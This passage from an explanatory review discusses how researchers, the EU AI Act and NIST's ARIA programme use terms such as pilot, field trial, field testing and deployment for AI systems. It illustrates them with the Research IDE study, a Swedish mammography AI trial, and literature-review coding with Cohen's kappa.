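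Recruitment can also reach people who would never have chosen the product. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 participants for each combination of age group and dialect or country, including Americans aged 55 and over. A shop's chat logs include only customers who were willing to chat, and usually don't record their age or dialect. If older customers mostly phone, the shop can't learn from its logs how the agent would treat them once the phone line closes. Both sources are biased, though. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) notes that online crowdworkers don't represent the general population, and that WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, has too many heavy users.

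### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares recruited participants with end-users on the same agent, using the same measure. Bean, Balepur, Seshadri and their colleagues all compare recruited people with simulations. *Free Lunch for User Experience* (2025) also compares different kinds of recruits. Ten students, 20 video game players from Prolific and simulated users tried the same set of AI-driven game characters, but the study didn't include people who had come across the characters while playing for fun.

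Microsoft's security products may offer the best chance to compare randomised trials with studies of live use. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) cites randomised trials of Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff, and separate studies of generative AI in live security operations. Researchers would need to establish that both kinds of study covered the same version of the same product and measured the same outcome.

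Publishing habits may partly explain the gap. Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026), in *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, recall complaints from 2007 and 2008 that reviewers in human–computer interaction had come to expect controlled usability studies at the expense of other methods. A team that has satisfied its reviewers with one study has little reason to repeat it with end-users, especially if the results might be worse.

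The evidence therefore supports each premise in some settings, but it doesn't provide a correction factor. If paid participants succeed 90% of the time, for example, researchers don't know how many points to subtract to get the rate for customers.

A large retailer could measure the difference for its own agent. It could take 900 refund conversations with customers, write the facts of each request on a card and have paid participants pursue the same requests with the same version of the agent. Employees who didn't know which conversations were real could then check every decision against the refund policy. By the same calculation as for the small shop, 900 conversations in each group would probably be enough to detect a difference between 80% and 85%. If the retailer found a difference, it would still have to work out whether the cause was the money at stake, the participants' awareness of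 the study or something the customers knew that the cards left out.

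## Pilots and field trials with volunteers

In some studies, people use an agent for their own work, but only for a limited time or in a limited group. Papers call these studies pilots, field trials or deployments, often without explaining their choice of term. A pilot is a limited release meant to evaluate a system or phase it in. In a field trial, recruited participants use a system in their own surroundings for days or weeks.

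### What happens when the study ends

A pilot and a field trial can look the same while they run. Suppose ten of the kettle shop's support staff use a refund agent on real cases for six weeks. This is a pilot if the shop plans to give the agent to its other forty staff unless it makes too many mistakes, but a field trial if a university team built the agent, asked for ten volunteers and will remove it after the six weeks.

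Staff treat the agent differently in a field trial because they know in advance that the trial will end. Staff in the pilot have a reason to learn the agent's quirks and complain about its faults, since they may have to work with it for years. Those in the field trial can tolerate most faults for six weeks and have little reason to rearrange their work around a tool they will soon lose. The shop also has to decide who may approve large refunds and who is responsible for mistakes before it can release the agent more widely, whereas a research team can often handle such matters by hand until the trial is over.

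Plans change, so it makes sense to classify a study by its original plan. A pilot still counts as a pilot if the shop cancels it. If the volunteers find the university's agent useful enough to keep after the six weeks, field deployment begins then.

As with the practitioner survey that counts pilots as deployed, the label "pilot" doesn't settle whether the people were end-users or recruited testers. (A "pilot study" can also be just a rehearsal. If three colleagues try out the request cards before the paid participants arrive, researchers call that a pilot too, though nobody plans to release anything.)

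Researchers in human–computer interaction use "deployment" more loosely. In the usual field trial, as Brown, Reeves and Sherwood (2011) describe it in *Into the Wild*, researchers give people a new system, typically one they have built themselves, and ask them to use it naturally outside the laboratory for anything from a few hours to a year. They list "deployments" among the method's many names. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, also treat field deployment as a study method in their review of 86 studies of robots that use language models. Their examples took place in classrooms, homes and care centres, and at public festivals. Deployment in this sense can be temporary, for example if a team takes a robot to a festival for a weekend and then returns it permanently to the laboratory.

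### Eight researchers and a week of writing

In *Probing the Future of Meta-Analysis*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe Research IDE, a writing program they built for people who review scientific literature. A writer who doubts a claim in a draft can mark it with a "hypothesis breakpoint", named after the markers programmers use to pause a program and inspect it. One AI agent then splits the claim into questions, a second searches the papers for evidence, a third compares their findings, and a fourth presents the evidence as supporting, sceptical or contradicting.

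The team recruited eight researchers, aged 23 to 31, from fields such as visualisation and quantum computing. All of them needed to review literature for their own research. After a 20-minute tutorial, they used the program on their own laptops for seven days, on something they were already writing. The abstract calls this week a "field deployment". The participants set 105 breakpoints during the week and then discussed the experience in a 90-minute workshop.

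That label is defensible because the participants would have had the writing to do without the study, which is not true of most user studies. They worked unsupervised and could decide when to open the program and which claims to check. A misleading answer could have ended up in a paper with their name on it. The setting probably also made the discussion more useful, since someone who spends an hour checking a stranger's text has less chance to notice that a tool disrupts their habits. Participants disagreed about whether the evidence should appear beside the draft as they write or in a separate view for checking everything at once, and Cheng and colleagues attribute this to their different working habits.

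The eight participants used Research IDE because the team had enrolled them. They needed to check their claims but didn't need this program to do it. The team asked them to use it for verification and encouraged them to set a breakpoint whenever they felt unsure. The trial lasted a week, and two of the authors ran the workshop that followed.

These objections outweigh the case for calling the study a field deployment, which needs end-users. Cheng and colleagues report no use of Research IDE except by people they had enrolled. The study is a fairly realistic field trial, because the participants brought their own work and did it unsupervised.

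The week itself also supplied less of the evidence than the label suggests, only the counts of breakpoints and labelled papers. The other findings come from the workshop, where participants chose cards with prompts such as "A moment of distrust" and matched them to items from mock usage logs to help them reconstruct what had happened. The abstract reports that users "strongly preferred this verification workflow", but the study gave them no alternative version to try.

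Cheng and colleagues describe the program as a probe, meant to provoke ideas for future tools. The workshop suits that purpose well, because a designer can use one participant's remark even if seven other people disagree with it. One participant, for example, was happy to insert citations by dragging papers into the text but insisted on personally writing the verbs.

### Enrolled at a routine appointment

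A study that enrols participants can still take place inside an ordinary service. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a good example, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, although the AI analyses X-ray images and isn't an agent.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, report that the national screening programme invited women to a mammogram as usual and mentioned the study in the letter and text-message reminders. Women who didn't want to take part could say so at their appointment, and Sweden's ethics authority waived the need for written consent. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that only 172 of the 106,106 women who had a mammogram during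 the trial declined to take part, about one in 600. However unusual those women were, their absence can hardly have changed the averages.

After each mammogram, software randomly assigned the images to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read the images. In the other, the AI first gave them a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas in images with higher scores. The radiologists knew which procedure was used, but the women didn't. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

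With the AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and needed 44% fewer readings. Their decisions affected real patients, since any woman they recalled had to come back for tests.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, the head of a breast-imaging unit in Barcelona says that the screening trial took place in a "real-world setting", which is a fair description. The women had come for a screening result, and the trial's procedure produced it. Enrolment added very little to their appointments, so they were still end-users of the screening service. Research IDE's participants, by contrast, could have finished their week's writing without the program.

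The trial is weaker evidence about consent, because the women were included unless they objected. If each had needed to read a long explanation and sign a form, many more might have declined, and those who signed would have been more aware of the study, although they would still have come for a mammogram.

The radiologists' situation was less ordinary, because they knew when they were working with the AI and had instructions to recall women whose images scored in the top 1% for risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Other instructions might have produced different results. But radiologists in any screening programme follow a protocol, just as support staff follow rules for refunds, so people who receive instructions may still be end-users.

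Gommers and colleagues conclude that AI-supported screening "may be considered for implementation in clinical practice". Adoption was a separate decision, so the trial was not a pilot in the sense of the first stage of a planned release. It was also not a field trial, because the women had come for screening and not to try a system for researchers. Knowing what happens after a study ends helps to distinguish a pilot from a field trial, but it can't establish why people took part.

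### Size and length

The mammography trial was very large and the Research IDE study very small, but size doesn't explain why their participants' situations differed, because a study with either kind of user can be small or large.

| | A few people | Thousands of people |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited participants | Research IDE: 8 researchers | The advertising experiment by Ju and Aral: more than 2,000 people, each working with another person or an AI agent |
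| End-users | An invented example: 10 employees of a small firm use an agent to chase unpaid invoices | The mammography AI: about 53,000 women in the group with AI |

The small firm's agent is in field deployment from the first morning that an employee uses it to chase a real invoice.

Researchers can now recruit very large groups cheaply. McMillan (2012), in a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, examined the use of app stores to find participants for trials "in the wild". App stores blur the line between volunteers and ordinary users, because one person may install an app to help the research team and another to share photos. Researchers can't tell from the number of downloads how many people there were of each kind.

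The length of a study also doesn't show whether it is a field deployment. A field trial with volunteers can last a year, while a product on sale to the public may have been in use for only a few days. The developers in METR's study worked with AI for many hours but were recruited participants throughout.

### Novelty and longer use

A study's length affects what it can find. People often behave differently with a system because it is new, and the difference fades as they get used to it. This novelty effect can increase use, because people are curious, or reduce success, because they don't yet know what to ask for.

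Cheng and colleagues write that a week allowed their participants to "move beyond the novelty effect". The paper gives only the total of 105 breakpoints, which is about 13 per person, or just under two a day. The group could have set 15 a day all week, or 60 on the first day and seven or eight on each of the others. Daily counts would help readers judge whether the novelty had worn off, and counts for each person would show whether one participant had set most of the breakpoints.

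A one-week trial can be too short to show whether people will keep using a system. schraefel, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Interaction*, installed a system in people's homes for four weeks. It detected when they stood up from a chair and invited them to do it twice, to build strength. Two of the three participants were a couple who lived together. They said afterwards that they had "continued to live normally", standing or sitting when they wanted to. The usage logs showed that they had largely stopped using the system after the first week. Their account may be true, but nobody could have told from it when they stopped. A one-week study would have counted them as users and ended just before they gave up. Three people are far too few to show how common this is.

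Logs are better than memory for showing when people used a system, but people may use it more in a field trial than they otherwise would. Brown and colleagues ran a trial of a photo-sharing app with 20 people in four groups, mainly to find out why trial participants behave as they do. Many felt obliged to the researchers and went looking for things to photograph, and one apologised for not commenting more. The researchers had also lent them expensive phones, which encouraged them to use the app. Psychologists call participants' tendency to adjust their behaviour to what they think researchers want "demand characteristics". Some of the 105 breakpoints in Research IDE may have the same cause.

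How researchers introduce a system can also influence what people do with it. Brown and colleagues gave all four groups the same written instructions, but told two groups that the app was for sharing photos and the other two that it was for football supporters. The first two groups used it at work and at home, while the others used it mostly for football. Participants in the Research IDE study were told that the program was for verification, and they praised it for that. Their praise may have been sincere, but they might have said more about searching if the researchers had introduced the same program as a search tool.

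One of the football groups used the app much less from about halfway through its four weeks. Brown and colleagues' explanation is that the group's two main matches were over, although the drop looks like a novelty effect. The other football group went to more matches and kept using the app. It also had one very keen member who urged his friends to take photos.

Researchers need to know how many occasions people had to use a system, as well as how often they used it. A shop's staff might give a refund agent 200 cases in the first week of January and 100 in the last because they are losing interest, or because refund requests fell by half once the Christmas returns were over. In the second case, they are still using the agent for the same share of requests.

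Brown and colleagues doubt that researchers could avoid demand characteristics by keeping their distance, because participants would fall back on their own ideas of how to behave in a trial. They also think that trials depend on participants' goodwill, and point out that people who merely download trial software feel less obligation, so it is hard to keep them using it. This is a problem for a team that wants to see its features in use. But a shop that wants to know whether its staff would choose the refund agent needs to see how much they use it when they feel no obligation, and a field trial can't easily show this. Brown and colleagues accept that a trial gives only a broad idea of how a technology would fare outside it.

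Some researchers have asked whether field trials are worth the effort, since they are expensive and laboratory studies can find many of the same faults. Others reply that many problems never appear in the laboratory.

Some trial results take years to collect. The mammography trial's early reports included the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but not those they had missed. Gommers and colleagues needed at least two years of follow-up to count the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. This rate was 12% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI may have made no difference. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. Screening with the AI also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without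 it.

The trial began in April 2021, and these results appeared in January 2026. A study of an AI agent that took this long would probably describe a version that was no longer available. A short trial avoids that problem but may record little more than people's first impressions. An organisation that keeps an agent running after a pilot can continue to collect the same measures through each update and report which version people were using in which weeks.

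## How EU law and NIST use the terms

A company may need an authority's permission before piloting an agent in the European Union. Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, an agent can interview real job applicants for months without legally being on the market. In one NIST evaluation programme in the United States, "field testing" means that volunteers carry out set tasks with a chatbot. Researchers who describe deployment in terms of end-users would label both cases differently from the Act and NIST.

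### The AI Act's definitions

The AI Act regulates the supply and use of AI systems, but its list of definitions has no entry for "deployment". Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces that list from the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026. To see how the terms work, suppose a software company has built an agent that interviews job applicants by phone, like the one Jabarian and Henkel studied, and hopes to sell it to a hotel chain in Spain.

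| Term | Meaning in the Act, in brief | For the interviewing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market | The first commercial supply of a system for distribution or use in the EU, whether paid or free | The company offers the finished agent to European employers |
| Putting into service | Supply for first use directly to a deployer, or for the supplier's own use in the EU, for the intended purpose | The company supplies the agent to the hotel chain for its first interviews |
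| Deployer | A person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity | The hotel chain |
| Testing in real-world conditions | A temporary test for the intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements | The hotel chain tries the unfinished agent on real applicants for four months |
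| Subject | A person who participates in such a test | An applicant who agrees to take part |

Researchers would probably say that the software company deployed the agent. Under the Act, the company is the "provider", and the hotel chain is the "deployer" because the chain uses the agent in its business. The applicants are neither, and the Act doesn't define "end-user". Applicants who take part in a test become "subjects", but so would volunteers with no interest in a hotel job. The term "subject" therefore doesn't distinguish end-users from recruited participants.

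In EU law, "placing on the market" and "putting into service" both refer to supply, so an agent can meet either definition before anyone uses it. Field deployment begins later, when someone first uses the agent, such as an applicant speaking to it by phone.

### Between research and the market

Under the EU AI Act, testing a system in real-world conditions doesn't count as placing it on the market or putting it into service, as long as the provider meets the Act's conditions for such tests. This is because a provider has to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and some of the evidence can come only from real use. If the test counted as putting the system into service, the provider would have to prove compliance before it could collect that evidence.

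The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system reaches the market, but "testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion". If an agent is tested in real job interviews, an applicant can lose a job because of a faulty interview, even if the agent is not yet for sale.

A separate exemption covers systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The sentence about real-world testing appears only in the first exemption. A university team that builds an agent purely to study it may therefore be exempt even if volunteers use the agent at home. The software company can't rely on this exemption, because it intends to sell its agent.

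### The conditions in Articles 60 and 61

Article 60 sets the conditions for tests outside a regulatory sandbox, a scheme where companies develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. It applies only to high-risk systems. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the interviewing agent needs permission. An agent that handles kettle refunds probably isn't high-risk, in which case Article 60 would neither restrict a shop's trial nor give the trial special legal status.

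The main conditions are:

- **Approval:** The company submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
- **Registration:** The company registers the test in an EU database, with exceptions for some sensitive uses.
- **Time limit:** The test lasts no longer than necessary, and at most six months. The company can extend it by up to six months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
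- **Consent:** Subjects give informed consent before they take part. There is an exception for law enforcement if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the subjects.
- **Oversight:** Qualified people supervise the test.
- **Reversibility:** People can reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

The company is also liable for damage that the test causes, and must report serious incidents.

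Article 61 lists what subjects need to know before they consent, including the purpose of the test, how long they will take part and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They may refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. The company must document their consent and give them a copy.

These rules protect applicants, but they also affect what a test can show, because applicants who consent may differ from those who decline. Similarly, applicants who chose PSG Global Solutions' AI interviewer differed from those who chose a human.

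The consent rule also prevents the company from running a natural field experiment under Article 60, because subjects in such an experiment don't know they are being studied. Article 60 applies only before a system reaches the market. Once the hotel chain has bought the agent, it could randomly assign applicants to the agent or a human without meeting Article 60's conditions, though data protection law and the Act's other duties would still apply. Natural field experiments on high-risk systems will therefore tend to take place after the systems go on sale.

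The time limit matters most for small employers. Suppose the hotel chain interviews 20 applicants a week and wants to know whether a change to the agent raises the share who finish the interview from 80% to 85%. As in the refund example, it needs about 900 people in each of two groups. Even with the extension, it would have only about 1,040 applicants in total. The limit is less of a problem for finding serious faults, which a test can reveal with far fewer people.

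### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, made real-world testing available for more products. Article 60 previously covered only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. The new wording, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The explanatory recitals refer to all of Annex I, but the binding text of Article 60 includes only Section A of that annex.

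Section B of Annex I lists other product laws, including those for cars and aircraft. For these products, the regulation created Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world testing. A state that allows it must adopt a framework and notify the European Commission before implementing it. The framework must require a testing plan agreed with the authorities and include most of Article 60's conditions, including the time limit and informed consent.

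Article 60a leaves out the duty to register the test in the EU database and the condition that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The recitals give no reason for omitting that condition, but it would be hard to apply to a car, since nobody can undo an emergency stop.

The drafting also appears to have a gap. The definition of testing in real-world conditions still refers only to the conditions in Article 57, which governs sandboxes, and Article 60. Read literally, it protects tests under those two articles, but not tests under Article 60a, from counting as putting a system into service. This may make little practical difference, because most of the Act doesn't apply directly to Section B products.

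Under the regulation, a company that tests a system in real-world conditions within a sandbox now includes its testing plan in the overall sandbox plan. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to get at least one sandbox running.

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the definitions have applied since 2 February 2025, while the Act's general start date, which covers the testing rules in Articles 60 and 60a, was 2 August 2026. A test that began that day could run until February 2027 without an extension, so there is little experience yet of how the rules work. The amending regulation also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, so companies can now test their products against requirements that don't bind them yet.

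### What NIST means by field testing

NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) in spring 2024 to study what happens when people use AI. ARIA is a research programme, so it doesn't certify products or decide whether anyone may sell them. It examines each application at three levels:

1. In model testing, a script sends the application fixed prompts to check that it works as its developer claims.
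2. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make it break its rules.
3. In field testing, people use it for ordinary tasks and answer questions about the experience.

For a meal-planning chatbot, the script might include a request for a vegetarian version of a barbecue menu. A red teamer would try to get a recipe containing an ingredient the user can't eat, and a field tester would plan a meal.

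*The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes field testing as examining applications "under regular use by people in pseudo-real world conditions". NIST planned to use federal government volunteers as testers in the pilot and to pay participants in later rounds. A later definition (NIST, 2025) drops "pseudo" and refers to human testers in "realistic settings", meaning use that might occur in the real world, whether or not it would have occurred without the test.

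The same glossary lists "user" as another name for a tester, and it includes a model tester, which is a set of prepared prompts, as a kind of tester. Taken literally, this means a "user" in ARIA doesn't have to be a person.

ARIA's scenarios are proxies, which resemble the situation of interest without reproducing it. In the TV Spoilers scenario, the chatbot must discuss a series without giving away the plot. The plot stands in for private or dangerous information, which NIST would not want to risk revealing in a test. Meal Planner tests whether a chatbot adapts to each person's needs, and Pathfinder tests whether it confidently invents facts about travel.

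*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) defends the use of proxy scenarios on practical grounds. Companies often record how their products perform in use, but they seldom release those records for research or collect them under research protocols. Proxy scenarios also let NIST repeat a test and compare systems on the same task, which are the usual strengths of studies with recruited participants. The document leaves each round of evaluation to establish whether a chatbot's success at protecting a TV plot predicts how well it protects medical records.

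### The ARIA pilot

The pilot was a trial run of the evaluation, not a limited release of a product. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report that five organisations submitted seven applications for the three scenarios. The applications were chatbots, although the rules also allowed developers to build them with agents.

Before each scenario, field testers had a "free play" session in which they could ask about any topic. The task instructions then began by asking them to imagine a need, such as "Suppose you want to plan some upcoming travel." Testers could exchange as many messages as they liked until they felt they had the information they needed. NIST's *ARIA Field Tester Orientation* told them to "interact as you normally would in real-world scenarios" and informed them that NIST would log the conversations.

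The testers took part because NIST had enrolled them, which makes them recruited participants in a user study. The instructions still left some room for their own interests. They could choose the TV series, the meal was supposed to suit their diet, and a few may have had a real trip to plan.

Testers rated how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the recommended trip, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". These ratings measured intentions rather than actions, so they did not reflect what an end-user would learn by taking the trip, such as whether the train existed.

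Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. The dialogues come from all three levels, including those with scripts and red teamers, so not all 508 are field tests.

NIST gives example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| Application | Model testing: annotators | Red teaming: annotators | Field testing: annotators | Field testing: testers' own ratings |
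|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| B, TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because each had a different task. Within a single application, results varied with the testing level and with who judged. The travel chatbot looked much safer with scripted prompts than with people, while the meal planner looked much riskier. Field testers also scored the meal planner better than the annotators did, perhaps because a tester may not notice an unsuitable ingredient. However, the sets of questions differed between levels, so part of each difference could come from the scoring.

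NIST expects the full programme to involve thousands of field testers. That would make the scores more precise and bring in a wider range of people, but the testers would still be recruited participants. On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. Other organisations that follow it may also adopt NIST's meaning of "field testing". Tabassi and colleagues use the phrase more broadly.

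The word "deployed" can mislead in a similar way. In an interview with AFCEA, a US association for defence technology professionals, NIST said that applications "are deployed to the ARIA evaluation environment". People used these applications, but only inside a test. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes the aim as assessing AI "used by people in real-world settings", without the qualifier "pseudo". A reader could reasonably expect data from people who needed a travel plan.

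### One hiring agent under three vocabularies

Suppose the Spanish hotel chain tests the interviewing agent for four months on 300 real applicants, with their informed consent and the authority's approval of the plan. The applicants wanted jobs before anyone mentioned a test, and the interviews affect whom the chain hires. In research terms, the applicants are end-users and the agent is in field deployment at the pilot stage, but under EU law the company has neither placed the agent on the market nor put it into service.

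None of ARIA's three levels fits this study well. The phrase "realistic settings" is broad enough to include a hotel chain's recruitment, but ARIA gives its testers a scenario, whereas these applicants are acting in their own situation.

Small changes to the study can change its label in one vocabulary and not in another.

| Study of the interviewing agent | Research terms | EU AI Act | ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
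| Before launch, 40 paid people play applicants on the company's test platform | User study with recruited participants | Exempt testing before the market | Field testing |
| Before launch, 300 real applicants take part with consent and an approved plan | Field deployment at the pilot stage | Testing in real-world conditions | No close match |
| The same, but the company never asks for approval or consent | Field deployment at the pilot stage | Probably putting into service, since the test doesn't meet the conditions | No close match |
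| After buying the agent, the chain randomly assigns applicants to it or a human and doesn't mention the study | Natural field experiment on a deployed agent | Use by a deployer | No close match |

The second and third rows describe the same applicants talking to the same agent about the same jobs. The rows differ in legal status because of approval and consent, which do not change why the applicants use the agent. A paper could therefore truthfully state that its agent was "not yet on the EU market" even though 300 end-users had depended on it for a job. It is also possible for a paper to report "field testing" in NIST's sense when its agent had no end-users.

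## How literature reviews classify papers, and how well coders agree

To count the papers that study an agent in field deployment, a reviewer has to choose one meaning of the term, write it down and apply it to every paper. Searching for the phrase isn't enough, because NIST and robotics researchers use similar words for different things, and many authors use them without defining them. Researchers call the written definitions a codebook and the people who apply them coders.

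### From a definition to a count

If a codebook contains only a one-sentence definition of field deployment, the first few papers will raise questions that the definition doesn't settle. Coders will have to decide whether a six-week pilot counts, what to do when authors don't say how people came to use the agent, and whether to count a deployment twice if two papers describe it. Unless the codebook has rules for these cases, coders will decide them differently, and one coder may decide the same case differently on different days.

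| Part of the codebook entry | Example for "field deployment" |
|---|---|
| Definition | End-users use the system in its intended setting for their own purposes |
| Include | A pilot in which support staff use a refund agent on their own cases |
| Exclude | Volunteers trying the agent at home because researchers asked them to |
| Evidence required | A passage that says who used the agent and why they had it |
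| If the paper doesn't say | Code "unclear", not "no" |
| Unit counted | Papers, with the name of each deployment recorded so that duplicates show up |

The rule for missing information matters because if coders record "no" when a paper doesn't say whether its agent was deployed, the review will undercount deployments, and readers won't be able to tell from the totals.

The rules for including papers also affect the count, before coding begins. Wang and colleagues' review of robot studies excluded a paper in which participants interacted with a robot already on sale, because the paper did not analyse the robot's language model. That makes sense in a review of what language models do for robots, but a reviewer counting deployed systems would have wanted to look at the paper. The two screeners disagreed about 16 papers, 11 of which were included in the review. The inclusion of about one in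 eight of the review's 86 papers therefore depended on how a disagreement was settled.

### Sixty-six papers on heating and ventilation

In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) coded 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models that help run heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). The systems diagnose faults in cooling plants, write energy models of buildings or choose temperature settings. Only some of them are agents, but the review has an unusually explicit scale for evidence, with each paper given one of six codes.

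| Evidence code | Meaning, in brief | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | No empirical evaluation | 0 |
| Simulation-only | Tests on a simulated building or synthetic data | 30 |
| Lab study | A structured experiment, or an evaluation by participants or experts, outside routine building operation | 9 |
| Retrospective field data | Offline analysis of past data from a working building | 23 |
| Pilot deployment | Short-term deployment in a real building, with measured outcomes | 4 |
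| Operational deployment | Sustained or repeated use in routine operation | 0 |

(The counts of 30 and 23 follow from totals given in the review. The conceptual category is empty because papers needed some evaluation to be included.)

Neubauer and colleagues treat only pilot and operational deployments as field evidence. Moving that line changes the result a great deal.

| What counts | Papers out of 66 | Share |
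|---|---|---|
| Operational deployments only | 0 | 0% |
| Pilots as well | 4 | 6% |
| Laboratory and participant studies as well | 13 | 20% |
| Retrospective field data as well | 36 | 55% |

More than half of these studies went beyond simulation, but none reported routine use. In the review, 13 papers meet a criterion for experimental or field realism, and 36 meet one for realistic data. Neubauer and colleagues warn that most of the nine lab studies were evaluations by participants or experts, not tests on physical equipment.

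The four pilot papers describe only three deployments, because two of them report the same trial. In that trial, a language model helped control the air conditioning in a real office with 30 workers, over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks. The later paper added an offline reanalysis. All four papers count towards the share of the literature with field evidence, but only three systems reached a building.

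The coders classified papers by what the researchers did rather than by how they described it. One team called its work on a hospital's cooling system a field study, but its methods section reports tests in a simulation calibrated to the plant, so the coders counted the paper as a simulation. Another team ran a month-long study with participants in a real office. The coders counted it as a lab study because the researchers trained and tested their model offline on the data they had collected, and nobody in the office had relied on the finished model.

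None of the six codes records whether people were end-users. A pilot requires a real building and measured outcomes, and a study in an office full of volunteers could meet both conditions. The 30 workers felt the temperature regardless of why they were there, but readers have to check the original papers to learn how they came to take part.

One reviewer did all of the coding, which Neubauer and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. A second coder might have questioned the classification of one paper, a ten-participant user study of an energy-advice chatbot listed in the appendix. Judging by the review's totals, it was coded as retrospective field data, even though the definition of a lab study includes evaluations by participants. There may be a good reason for this, for instance if the researchers also analysed old records. Reclassifying the paper as a lab study would raise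 the 13 to 14 and leave the number of pilots at four.

A second coder would also have helped with a conflict of interest. Members of the review team had co-written two of the 66 papers, including one of the only three that the team rated as close to practical use. The team disclosed the co-authorship and reports applying the same criteria to every paper.

Neubauer and colleagues found no evidence of sustained use, but they searched only one index of peer-reviewed publications in English, up to the end of March 2026. They deliberately left out preprints and vendors' demonstrations, and a company that has run a maintenance assistant in its buildings for two years has little reason to write a journal article about it. Some buildings may therefore have systems in sustained use that the review did not cover.

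### The same words in other reviews

Small counts are especially sensitive to the rule for classifying papers. In *SPHERE*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a standard form for describing evaluations of human–AI systems. They applied it to 39 papers from conferences on human–computer interaction and computational linguistics, and found that only two had deployed a system in the real world. In one, participants used ContextCam in their daily lives for three days. In the other, members of the public used a dialogue system for over six months.

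A reviewer who requires end-users might exclude ContextCam, because its three-day study looks like a field trial with recruited participants, although that would need checking against the original paper. Excluding it would halve the number of papers counted as field deployments, from two of 39 (5%) to one (3%).

The form's other categories don't separate the two studies. It classes any study that lasts days or longer as "long-term", so three days and six months receive the same code. It also has a category for evaluation by users, but the examples include crowdworkers. Anyone applying the stricter rule would have to reread both papers.

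Wang and colleagues found many more, coding 17 of their 86 robot studies (20%) as "field deployments". A paper could receive several method codes, and four of the 17 also count as laboratory experiments.

Wang and colleagues' category depends mainly on place, whereas Neubauer and colleagues also require measured outcomes in a working building. The three percentages therefore don't show that robots reach the field three times as often as the systems in the other two reviews. A valid comparison would require applying one rule to all 191 papers.

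### Agreement by chance

Even a clear rule leaves room for judgement, so careful reviewers have two people code the same papers independently and then measure how often they agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of papers that both coders classified the same way. For a rare category, this percentage can be high even when the coders disagree about most of the papers that either of them placed in it.

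Suppose two coders read 100 papers and decide whether each describes a field deployment.

| | Coder B: deployed | Coder B: not deployed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: deployed** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Coder A: not deployed** | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 papers. But both say "not deployed" nearly all the time, and two people who did that without reading anything would agree on most papers too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

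κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each coder assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Each coder labels 6% of the papers "deployed", so by chance both would choose "deployed" for 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of papers and "not deployed" for 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36%. These sum to a p_e of about 88.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

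A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two coders' kappa was 0.29, so their agreement was only 29% of the way from chance to perfect.

The table shows why. At least one coder called ten papers deployed, but both coders did so for only two of them. The 90 papers that neither coder called deployed account for almost all of the 92% agreement. If deployed papers had been common, with both coders calling 46 papers deployed, neither calling another 46 deployed, and the same eight disagreements, agreement would still be 92% but kappa would be 0.84.

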